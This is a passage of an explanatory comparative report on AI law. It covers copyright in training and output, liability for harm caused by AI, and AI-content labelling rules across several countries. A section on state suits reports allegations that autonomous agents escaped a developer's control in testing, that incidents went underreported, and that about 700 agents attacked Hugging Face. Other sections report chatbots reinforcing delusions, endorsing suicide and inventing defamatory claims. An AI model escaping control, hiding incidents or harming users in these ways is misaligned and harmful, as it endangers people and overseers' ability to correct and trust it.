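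The Third Circuit stressed that Ross's system was not generative, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in other AI suits to test the reasoning almost immediately. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) takes the rightsholders' view. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) takes the other side, arguing that the court damaged fair use and misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

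There are good reasons to read *Ross* narrowly. Before the ruling, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that the headnotes were less creative than the material in the big generative AI suits, and that Ross competed more directly with the copyright owner. The decision also does not bind courts in California. It would be a serious problem for a company that trained on an encyclopaedia to sell a rival one, but less of a problem for a company that trained a general chatbot on novels.

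### Pirated copies

How a company gets its copies can matter as much as what it does with them. Midpage's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* shows that Alsup analysed each of Anthropic's uses separately. He held that scanning print books the company had bought was fair use because each digital copy replaced a paper one. Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from pirate sites and kept them in a permanent "central library", which he held was not fair use.

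Alsup leaned towards a broader rule against piracy. A passage in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) calls piracy of books that are otherwise available "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the company trains on the files immediately and then discards them. He did not base his decision on that rule, because Anthropic had kept pirated books that it had decided never to use for training. Anthropic later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the point.

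Meta had also taken books from pirate libraries. Chhabria judged the downloading together with the training it was for, and the piracy did not defeat Meta's defence. So the two judges both allowed the training, but they disagreed about how to treat pirated copies as well as about market dilution.

### Laws that permit training in advance

The EU, Japan and Singapore address AI training through text and data mining exceptions, which allow copying works for automated analysis without the owner's permission. The EU adopted its exception in a 2019 directive, before chatbots were in wide use. Article 4 covers commercial companies, provided they have lawful access to the works and the owners have not opted out by reserving their rights. A separate exception in Article 3 covers scientific research by research organisations and has no opt-out.

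Lawyers have disagreed about whether Article 4 covers the training of generative models. The first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, came from Hungary, where a website operator called Like Company is suing Google over the Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, one of the advocates general who advise the Court, delivered an opinion that the Article 4 exception generally permits training on protected works, according to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

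That opinion does not bind the judges, who have only begun their deliberations. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, so he advised the Court not to answer the training questions, which he considered hypothetical. He also cautioned that some of his views on hypothetical matters might change in future cases. If the judges follow his advice, this case will produce no binding EU rule on training.

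Szpunar also checked training against the three-step test, an international limit on copyright exceptions. The test entered the Berne Convention in 1967, and later treaties extended it. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with a work's normal exploitation, and must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. For example, an exception that let anyone copy any textbook for any educational purpose might be too broad to be a special case, and it would conflict with normal exploitation because publishers earn their money by selling textbooks to students.

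Training is harder to assess, because free training conflicts with a work's normal exploitation only if copyright owners have a claim to the market for training licences. Szpunar concluded that the exception passes all three steps. However, Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, notes that Szpunar also accepted that such a market exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. The test applies to fair use and to Asian exceptions too, but its terms are loose enough for countries to pass very different laws and all claim to satisfy it.

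Japan's exception, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, took effect in 2019. It permits the use of a work for data analysis, or for any other purpose besides letting someone enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. Copyright owners cannot opt out, but the exception does not apply where the use would unreasonably prejudice their interests, a phrase close to the last part of the three-step test. Official guidance from 2024 suggests that a company loses the exception if it trains a model partly to reproduce the expression in particular works.

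Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis", including by companies. The user must have lawful access to the work, so someone who bypasses a paywall cannot rely on the exception. Contract terms cannot override the exception, so a publisher can charge for access to a database but cannot forbid subscribers to analyse the articles in it.

Britain considered joining this group but changed its mind. Its copyright exception for text and data analysis covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government said it preferred an EU-style exception with an opt-out for owners. About 3 percent of respondents to its online survey supported that option. In March 2026, in the report that proposed ending copyright in computer-generated works, the government said it no longer had a preferred option. Britain still has no specific exception for commercial training.

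### Does a trained model contain copies?

Within a week in November 2025, courts in London and Munich gave opposite answers. Getty Images, a picture agency, had sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, the image generator from *Li v. Liu*. Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It then argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. On 4 November Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing such as software could be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one, because its weights did not store Getty's photographs and never had.

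GEMA, a society that collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich. It showed that OpenAI's models returned the lyrics of nine well-known songs, largely word for word, in response to simple requests. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court held that the lyrics were present in the models' weights and that this counted as reproduction, even though the text existed only as probabilities spread over many numbers, because the models could still produce it. The court also held that the text and data mining exception covers copies made for analysis, but not a lasting copy of the work inside the finished product.

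The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. GEMA proved that the models could reproduce particular songs, while the expert evidence in London was that Stable Diffusion does not store its training images. Getty based its argument mainly on how the model was made. A British judge given GEMA's evidence might find that a language model contains copies, and a German judge might see no copy in a model that cannot reproduce a given picture. Much can depend on the particular model. In *Kadrey*, the plaintiffs' own expert could not get Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of their books.

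The two courts still differed in approach. The Munich court inferred that the model contained a work because the model reproduced it, whereas the London judge looked at what the weights store. Both are first-instance judgments. Getty obtained permission in December 2025 to appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy, and the Munich judgment was open to appeal when delivered. The question matters greatly to companies that distribute models, because if a model contains copies, everyone who downloads it makes new ones, even if nobody ever asks it for song lyrics.

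### When a chatbot fetches the news

Many chatbots search the web and add the text they find to the model's input, and the model then writes an answer based on it. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. A publisher can therefore lose readers to a model that never trained on its articles.

Like Company, which makes this complaint, runs a website about Lake Balaton that earns money from advertising and has no paywall. Its example is a July 2023 article about a singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when a user asked for a summary, Gemini's answer included a special pool, 25 metres long and 5 metres deep, and critics' fears for the dolphins, neither of which was in the article.

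Like Company relies on a right, separate from copyright, that the 2019 directive gave press publishers over the online use of their publications. In Szpunar's view, this right protects the way an article is written but not the facts in it. A chatbot that retrieves an article can infringe the right by getting around a technical barrier such as a paywall, or by reusing the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Paraphrasing does not necessarily avoid infringement, and a publisher that leaves its site open has not agreed to the reuse by doing so. But the answer about the invented dolphin pool probably did not infringe anything, because so little of it came from the article.

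Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, had argued that short paraphrased summaries fall outside the press publishers' right, and that training is not reproduction because it encodes statistical patterns. Szpunar accepted neither argument in full. He found that training does involve reproduction, though the exception generally covers it, and he did not rule out that a close paraphrase could infringe.

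Schrepel instead criticises the opinion's statements about the market, counting 34, of which 18 have no source. The most important is that publishers are in a strong bargaining position because chatbots need their articles. But according to the opinion itself, the same Google software collects pages for both search and Gemini, so a publisher that blocks it may become less visible in search results. A small news site would be unlikely to take that risk, and Gemini could use another site's report on the dolphins. If Schrepel is right, a publisher may have a legal right to refuse but depend too much on search to use it.

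### Who is responsible for the output

The Munich court held OpenAI responsible for the copied lyrics in its models' output, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the models, and GEMA's prompts had simply asked for the lyrics. The court rejected the argument that users make the infringing copies because they type the prompts. It left open whether a user who works hard to provoke a copy might be responsible instead.

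Chinese courts have considered the question in two cases about Ultraman, a superhero from Japanese television. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held a website's operator liable for generating pictures of the character on request, even though the operator had only bought access to another company's model. The court awarded 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) and ordered the operator to stop its service from producing such pictures in response to ordinary prompts. It refused to order the removal of Ultraman from the training data, because the operator had not trained the model.

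The second platform, in Hangzhou, let users upload pictures and train small add-on models, which others could use to generate the same character. Here the users had supplied the Ultraman pictures. The court found that the platform had contributed to their infringement, since it profited from the service and should have noticed models of such a famous character. It awarded 30,000 yuan, and a higher court upheld the ruling in December 2024. The Hangzhou court also favoured a fairly lenient approach to training and a stricter one to output, although its ruling did not depend on this.

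Szpunar proposes a similar rule for retrieved answers, under which a provider is responsible if copying is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it. China and the EU may therefore end up applying much the same test in practice, based on what a provider did to stop its system from copying.

It is too early to count India on either side, because its courts have not reached a final decision on training or on output. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024. The court set out to decide whether storing ANI's stories for training infringes copyright, whether using them to answer questions does, and whether India's fair dealing rules excuse either. Its interim ruling of 24 July 2026 applies only until it decides the whole case, and an appeal is pending.

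### How much the rulings have in common

Many of these authorities seem to be reaching a similar compromise by different routes. They often let companies train on protected works but object when the system gives users recognisable copies or a substitute for the original.

| | Training | Trained model | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Fair use in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, but not in *Ross* | Undecided in these three cases | Undecided in these three cases |
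| **EU** | Generally lawful without an opt-out, in Szpunar's non-binding view | A copy if it has memorised the work, according to the Munich court | Memorised lyrics infringe, according to the Munich court; some retrieved answers infringe, in Szpunar's view |
| **United Kingdom** | No exception for commercial training | Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy | Getty dropped this claim |
| **China** | Hangzhou court favoured leniency | Undecided in the Ultraman cases | Platforms liable for Ultraman pictures |
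| **Japan** | Lawful unless it unreasonably harms owners | Not covered by a specific rule | Ordinary copyright rules apply |
| **Singapore** | Lawful with lawful access | Not covered by a specific rule | Ordinary copyright rules apply |
| **India** | Pending | Pending | Pending |

The agreement about output is real but not very surprising, because printing someone else's song lyrics without permission infringed copyright in most countries long before AI. Courts have mostly applied the same rule to AI. There is also less US evidence for this agreement than commentary sometimes implies, because none of the three US rulings had to decide whether a chatbot's answer infringed copyright.

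The opinions also differ on what counts as a "substitute". Szpunar requires an answer that recognisably reuses the original's expression. In *Ross*, the company lost because its product competed with Westlaw, even though its output contained none of Westlaw's text. Chhabria would even consider competition from books that resemble no particular original. American law could therefore be stricter than European law on some training, despite fair use's reputation for leniency.

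*GEMA* also weakens the pattern, because a permission to train is much less useful if the resulting model is unlawful whenever it has memorised something. Developers can reduce memorisation, for instance by removing duplicate texts from the training data, but they cannot guarantee that a large model has memorised nothing. The Munich court's view would therefore leave them exposed to liability even where Article 4 covers the training.

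Countries differ most on what owners can refuse and whether anyone pays them. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) argues that lawmakers must trade easier access to data against direct benefits for its owners. Biga adds that owners keep their rights over output even where training is free. This is true, but those rights do not help a novelist if a model learns from her books without reproducing them.

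The EU's opt-out is meant to give owners that control, but it works only if companies can recognise and respect it. In *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission, Creative Commons complains that opting out has no agreed standard and that companies ignore existing tools. It proposes an EU registry of opt-outs and a levy to support openly available information, but opposes giving individual owners a right to payment. An Indian government committee proposed nearly the reverse in December 2025. Under its plan, owners could not stop companies from training on lawfully accessed works, but a central body would collect royalties for the owners. Mass Law Blog suggests that collective or compulsory licences might suit the United States better than deciding each fair-use case separately.

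Suppose a company lawfully buys a thousand romance novels and trains a model on them. The model generates new romances that copy no passage, and sales of the old ones fall. Alsup would see no harm that copyright law recognises, while Chhabria would let the novelists try to prove market dilution. In the EU, on Szpunar's reading, the training is generally lawful if the novelists have not opted out and infringes their copyright if they have. Opting out would make no difference in Singapore and probably none in Japan. Under the Indian proposal, the novelists could not refuse the training, but the company would owe them royalties.

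## Who pays when an AI system causes harm?

A copyright owner can usually point to the work that a company copied, but people harmed by AI in other ways often have more trouble showing what went wrong. Under fault liability, a defendant pays only if it acted carelessly or deliberately. Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the injuries it causes, however careful the maker was. The person suing usually bears the burden of proof, and so loses if the evidence is unclear. Platform immunity, such as Section 230 in the United States, protects websites from liability for what their users post.

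All of these rules are hard to apply to AI. Suppose a chatbot encourages a man's delusions for three months and he then hurts himself. To prove the company was careless, he would have to show what it should have done differently in training or testing, and that this would have changed conversations months later. The company holds most of the evidence, and the chatbot may answer differently if he repeats his questions. Under strict liability he would not have to prove carelessness, but that rule developed for objects such as cars and kettles, and courts often treated software as a service or as information. Immunity laws were designed for harmful words written by users, whereas a chatbot's words come from the company's own system.

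### Software as a product in the EU

The EU wrote its 1985 rules on defective products for mostly standalone physical goods, as Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) explains. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a person's own device or on a company's servers. An injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove carelessness.

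The directive also makes a defect and its link to the harm easier to prove. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The presumption most useful against AI companies applies where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* notes that companies can rebut these presumptions with their own evidence.

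The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not damaged reputations or purely financial losses. Companies may also argue that harmful words are information and not a product. In 2021 the EU's top court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble keeps information outside the rules. A family suing over a chatbot would answer that the defect lay in the software's design, and courts will have to decide whether to treat a chatbot's harmful words as information or as the result of a design defect.

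Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Jones Day (2026) reported in June that only about a third of the 27 states had published draft bills, so many will probably be late. A directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, so someone injured in a late state would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. Some rules will differ even among states that meet the deadline. For example, each state can decide, within limits, whether a company escapes liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

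A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have dealt with fault. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it in September 2022. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. This would have helped people whom product liability leaves out, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased screening program. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Industry groups had argued that other new EU laws made the proposal unnecessary. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on it, accused the Commission of choosing legal uncertainty that would benefit only big technology companies. The EU is getting common rules for defective AI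 products, but claims based on fault still depend largely on the laws of its 27 member states.

### American suits over deaths and delusions

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbots, in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. Garcia argued that the company was strictly liable. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in its output. She also declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

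JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the suit after the parties agreed to settle, and gave them 90 days to finalise the deal. According to CNN's Clare Duffy, the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. No jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused Setzer's death, so the case produced only an early ruling by a trial judge.

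*Raine v. OpenAI* may produce a fuller answer. Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued in San Francisco that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. In its defence, quoted by the think tank AEI, OpenAI says ChatGPT told Raine more than 100 times to contact people he trusted, crisis lines or other help. This defence concerns causation as well as whether OpenAI took enough care, because a jury might find the warnings inadequate and still doubt that better ones would have saved him.

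In February 2026, a California court grouped twelve similar suits, including *Raine*, for pretrial work in San Francisco. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. In October, lawyers filed four more suits that they expect to join the group.

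Causation is even harder to prove when another person does the harm. A widow has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman who killed her husband at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

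American defamation suits against AI companies have so far produced little case law. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters faced accusations of embezzlement. In May 2025 a state judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The journalist had not believed the answer, and ChatGPT had warned him that it could be wrong. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI had been negligent or that he had lost anything. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its chatbot had linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser, so no court ruled on his claim.

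### State law and federal attempts to override it

Most American injury claims rest on state law, so liability rules can differ between states as well as between countries. California's AB 316, passed in 2025, bars companies from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm", but it does not lower the burden of proof. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) explains that companies can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame someone else.

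Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of them, but it exempted general laws that treat AI like anything else. Ordinary negligence and product liability suits would probably have survived the ban, while AB 316, which singles out AI, might not have. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

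State attorneys general have also been using general laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states' main charge is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Iowa added a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction.

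California's suit of 16 November 2026 centres on such agents. In July about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

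California has chosen claims under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. These claims avoid much of the difficulty in the injury suits because neither requires the state to prove that a defective product injured a particular person. That matters here because Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets.

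The state is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted every user the company had misled, the total would be enormous. The suit has only just begun, and the state's claims are unproven.

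### Who is responsible for a chatbot's words

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for its chatbot's mistake. The chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after their flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay just over C$800, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. The decision does not bind other courts.

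A higher court in Hamm, Germany, has rejected a similar argument. According to DLA Piper, a chatbot on a beauty clinic's website described two doctors as specialists in plastic surgery, allegedly without justification. The court held the doctors responsible under German unfair competition law, but allowed an appeal to the country's top civil court.

In May 2026 the Munich Regional Court considered a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. When users searched for a certain publisher together with the German word for "scam", the overview included a claim that the publisher lured customers into subscription traps. The summary mixed up the publisher with other businesses, and nothing in the linked pages connected them.

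In LG München I (2026), the court granted the publisher an interim injunction. It held that the overview was Google's own statement because it presented new claims in its own words and structure. German law allows someone to demand an end to such a violation without proving fault. EU protection for services that host other people's content did not apply. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) finds the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

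Google argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a reader's ability to check a false statement does not normally excuse whoever publishes it, and that a summary everyone had to verify would be much less useful. It also worried that if Google were not liable, the publisher bringing the case would have nobody to sue, since the linked websites had never made the accusations. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome the ruling as needed accountability, while So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, reports that Google disputes it. The court did not have to decide whether Google must check its overviews before anyone complains, because the publisher had already complained by email and through Google's online form.

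A Hamburg court also held the operator of Grok, a chatbot on the social network X, liable for the chatbot's false claim that a German association received government money (OECD, *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*, 2026).

### Fault in the Chinese rulings

The Hangzhou Internet Court requires more from the person suing. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it described a campus that does not exist. When the user objected, the chatbot promised 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong and suggested suing in that court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan. According to City News Service, the court ruled that an AI system has no legal capacity, so its promise could not be a binding offer.

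The user's other claim, for being misled, also failed. Sixth Tone explains that the court classed the chatbot's output as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove fault and actual harm. Neither side appealed, and the lawyer Ivy Liang confirms that the judgment is final.

The Hangzhou ruling and the Air Canada decision had different outcomes, but both required negligence and a loss. Moffatt had spent money relying on the airline's information about its own fares. The EU directive would not have compensated the Chinese user either, because although it treats software as a product, it excludes purely financial losses. The Hangzhou ruling is therefore weak evidence of how a Chinese court would rule if a chatbot had contributed to a death.

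Chinese claimants have won when an AI system's false answer damaged their reputation. A court ordered Baidu to apologise after its AI system wrongly claimed that a lawyer had a criminal conviction, according to OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026). MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) describes an appeal ruling, possibly in the same dispute, that held a provider liable but did not impose strict liability.

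A Beijing ruling on a cloned voice shows how courts can divide damages among several companies according to fault. A voice actor, whom the court calls Yin, made recordings for a media company. That company gave them to a software company, which used one to build a text-to-speech product. The product then reached an app through a reseller and a cloud platform. Yin sued all five companies.

The Beijing Internet Court held that Yin had rights in the artificial voice because listeners could recognise him in it. The media company owned the copyright in the recordings, but that did not give it the right to let others clone his voice. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the media company and the software company had to pay damages. The app's operator, the reseller and the cloud platform were not at fault and paid nothing,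 but the app's operator had to apologise. A Chinese court can therefore order some remedies without finding fault, which brings it closer to the Munich court than the word "fault" suggests. Nobody appealed the Beijing judgment, so it is final too.

### An invented conviction in three countries

Suppose a school is about to hire a teacher, Maria Keller, and asks a chatbot about her. The chatbot falsely says she has a fraud conviction, and the school withdraws its offer. The table shows how a claim against the chatbot's provider would probably proceed in each country.

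| | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | Defamation | Violation of her personality rights | Violation of her right to reputation |
| **Likely defence** | Warnings told users not to rely on the answer, and the company took reasonable care | The information came from other websites, and users know they must check it | The company took reasonable care and corrected the error promptly |
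| **Burden of proof** | Keller generally proves falsity, fault and loss | The company generally proves that the accusation is true; Keller proves fault only if she wants damages | Keller proves fault and harm to obtain damages |
| **Likely remedy** | Damages | An order not to repeat the claim, with fines of up to €250,000 per breach | An apology and correction, perhaps with modest damages |

Keller has a better case in the United States than Walters did, because the school believed the chatbot and she lost a job. She would still have to show what a careful company would have done differently, and the provider might claim platform immunity or free speech. If she won, she would probably receive more money than in the other two countries.

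In Germany, a woman whom an AI system has described falsely could get a court order without having to argue about how the company trained or tested its model. She could also use EU data protection law to demand a correction. The Munich court did not apply that law only because the claimants in its case were companies, which the law does not protect. But an AI company cannot easily remove one false association from a trained model, so it might comply by blocking all answers about her.

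In China, the Baidu case suggests she would get an apology. Damages would depend on what the company knew and how it responded, so a complaint it had ignored would be valuable evidence.

### Responsibility, proof and insurance

Countries disagree mostly about whether the injured person must prove fault and who has to produce the evidence. They disagree less about who is liable. Courts in Canada, Germany and China have all held companies responsible for what their AI systems produced, and California has barred companies from blaming the system itself. However, American platform immunity could still protect a provider that a German court would hold responsible.

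Those differences can still decide who bears the loss. Suppose an injury is worth €1 million and a lawsuit costs €250,000. If the victim has a 20 percent chance of proving carelessness, the claim is worth €200,000 on average, which is less than the lawsuit costs, so the victim bears the loss even though the company is responsible in principle. If a presumption raises the chance to 60 percent, the claim is worth €600,000 on average and the victim has reason to sue.

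Contracts reduce these differences for businesses more than for victims. A hospital can ask the developer of a diagnostic system to cover its losses, and use the same clause in Germany and the United States. The clause determines whether the hospital or the developer pays in the end, but it cannot bind someone like Keller, who never signed it. The EU directive also forbids companies to contract out of their liability to an injured person.

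Insurers could do more, for instance by demanding the same tests and records from AI companies everywhere, but some are moving towards covering less. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A company without cover still owes its victims the same compensation, but a small one may be unable to pay.

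## Must AI-made content be labelled, and do the duties match?

Labelling rules require people to be told that a picture, recording or text came from an AI system before they rely on it, whereas liability rules apply after someone has been harmed. A visible label is a notice that people can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a video. An embedded label is a machine-readable mark that can be stored in a file's metadata (descriptive information saved with the content) or in the content itself as a watermark, a pattern of changes to pixels or sound too small for people to notice.

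Anyone can crop out a visible label, and a screenshot creates a new file without the original's metadata. A watermark may survive the screenshot, but only software that knows the pattern can detect it.

Lawmakers also have to decide who must label the content. The provider knows its system made the content but loses control of it once a user downloads it. The user knows what the content is for but may be trying to deceive people. The platform that shows the content to the public often cannot tell where it came from.

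### Duties for everyone in China

China places duties on all three. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Providers must embed a label in the metadata and add a visible one where the content could confuse or mislead the public. If a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the provider may supply it once the user has accepted responsibility for labelling, but must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months.

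Platforms must check the metadata of uploaded content for an AI mark. If they find one, they must tell viewers that the content is AI-made. If there is no mark but the user declares the content to be AI-made, they must tell viewers that it may be. If there is no mark or declaration but they find other traces of AI, they must label the content "suspected". Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or hide a label or supply tools for doing so. The measures leave penalties to other laws.

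China's mandatory national standard GB 45438-2025 specifies the labels. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, an audio label can be a spoken notice or a rhythm of short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI". Watermarks are optional.

### Providers and professional users in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides the duties differently, between providers of AI systems and "deployers", the organisations and professionals who use them. Providers must embed a machine-readable mark in synthetic text, images, audio and video, and make the content detectable as AI-made. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-made text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

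The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads these duties, though only the EU's top court can give a binding interpretation. The Act defines a deepfake as realistic content resembling "existing" people, objects, places or events. The Commission takes "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a convincing video of an invented person counts, but one of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. People who make deepfakes for purely personal purposes need not label them, even if they post them on social media. The Act also does not require platforms to label what others upload, though the Commission encourages them to preserve existing labels.

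The duties began on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, kept that date but gave older systems more time to add embedded labels. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to add them. The delay did not apply to visible labels on deepfakes.

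Companies can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, to show that they comply. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must prove that its own methods are adequate.

### South Korea, India, California and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that develop AI or offer AI services must indicate that output is AI-made, and the notice must be clear when people could mistake the output for reality. People who only use such a service have no duty under the Act. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

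India amended its IT Rules in February 2026 to require labels on realistic AI-made audio, images and video, but not on text alone. Services that let people create such content must attach a prominent visible label and, where feasible, permanent metadata or a similar mark. Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask users whether an upload is AI-made and take technical steps to check the answer. An earlier draft required the label to cover at least 10 percent of the picture, but the government dropped that threshold.

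California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users. They must embed a label in images, audio and video, let users add a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved the start date from January to 2 August 2026, the same as the EU's. It also added duties for large platforms from January 2027, including showing users information about a file's origin.

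Britain has no general labelling law. The government's March 2026 copyright report favoured working with industry on good practice.

| | Who must label | Content | Label | Main exemptions | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | Providers, platforms and users | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Visible and embedded | Copies without a visible label, on request | Set by other laws | 1 September 2025 |
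| **EU** | Providers embed; professional users label visibly | Embedded for most output; visible for deepfakes and some text | Visible and embedded | Personal use, routine editing, reviewed text; lighter rule for art and satire | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; the lower for small firms | 2 August 2026; 2 December for embedded labels from older systems |
| **South Korea** | AI companies | Output of generative AI | Visible or embedded; clear notice if realistic | People who only use AI; lighter rule for art | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 22 January 2026 |
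| **India** | Services for making or sharing content | Realistic audio, images and video | Visible and embedded | Routine editing | Loss of platform immunity | 20 February 2026 |
| **California** | Large providers; large platforms from 2027 | Images, audio and video | Embedded; visible at the user's choice | Text; smaller providers | $5,000 per violation per day | 2 August 2026 |
| **United Kingdom** | No general duty | None specified | Industry practice | None needed | None | None |

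The five laws are more alike on embedded labels than on visible ones. China, the EU, India and California all require some form of machine-readable mark, and South Korea accepts one. But a realistic AI-made video must carry a visible label in China, while it can lawfully appear without one in California. In the EU, whether it needs one depends on who posts it.

### One video in five cities

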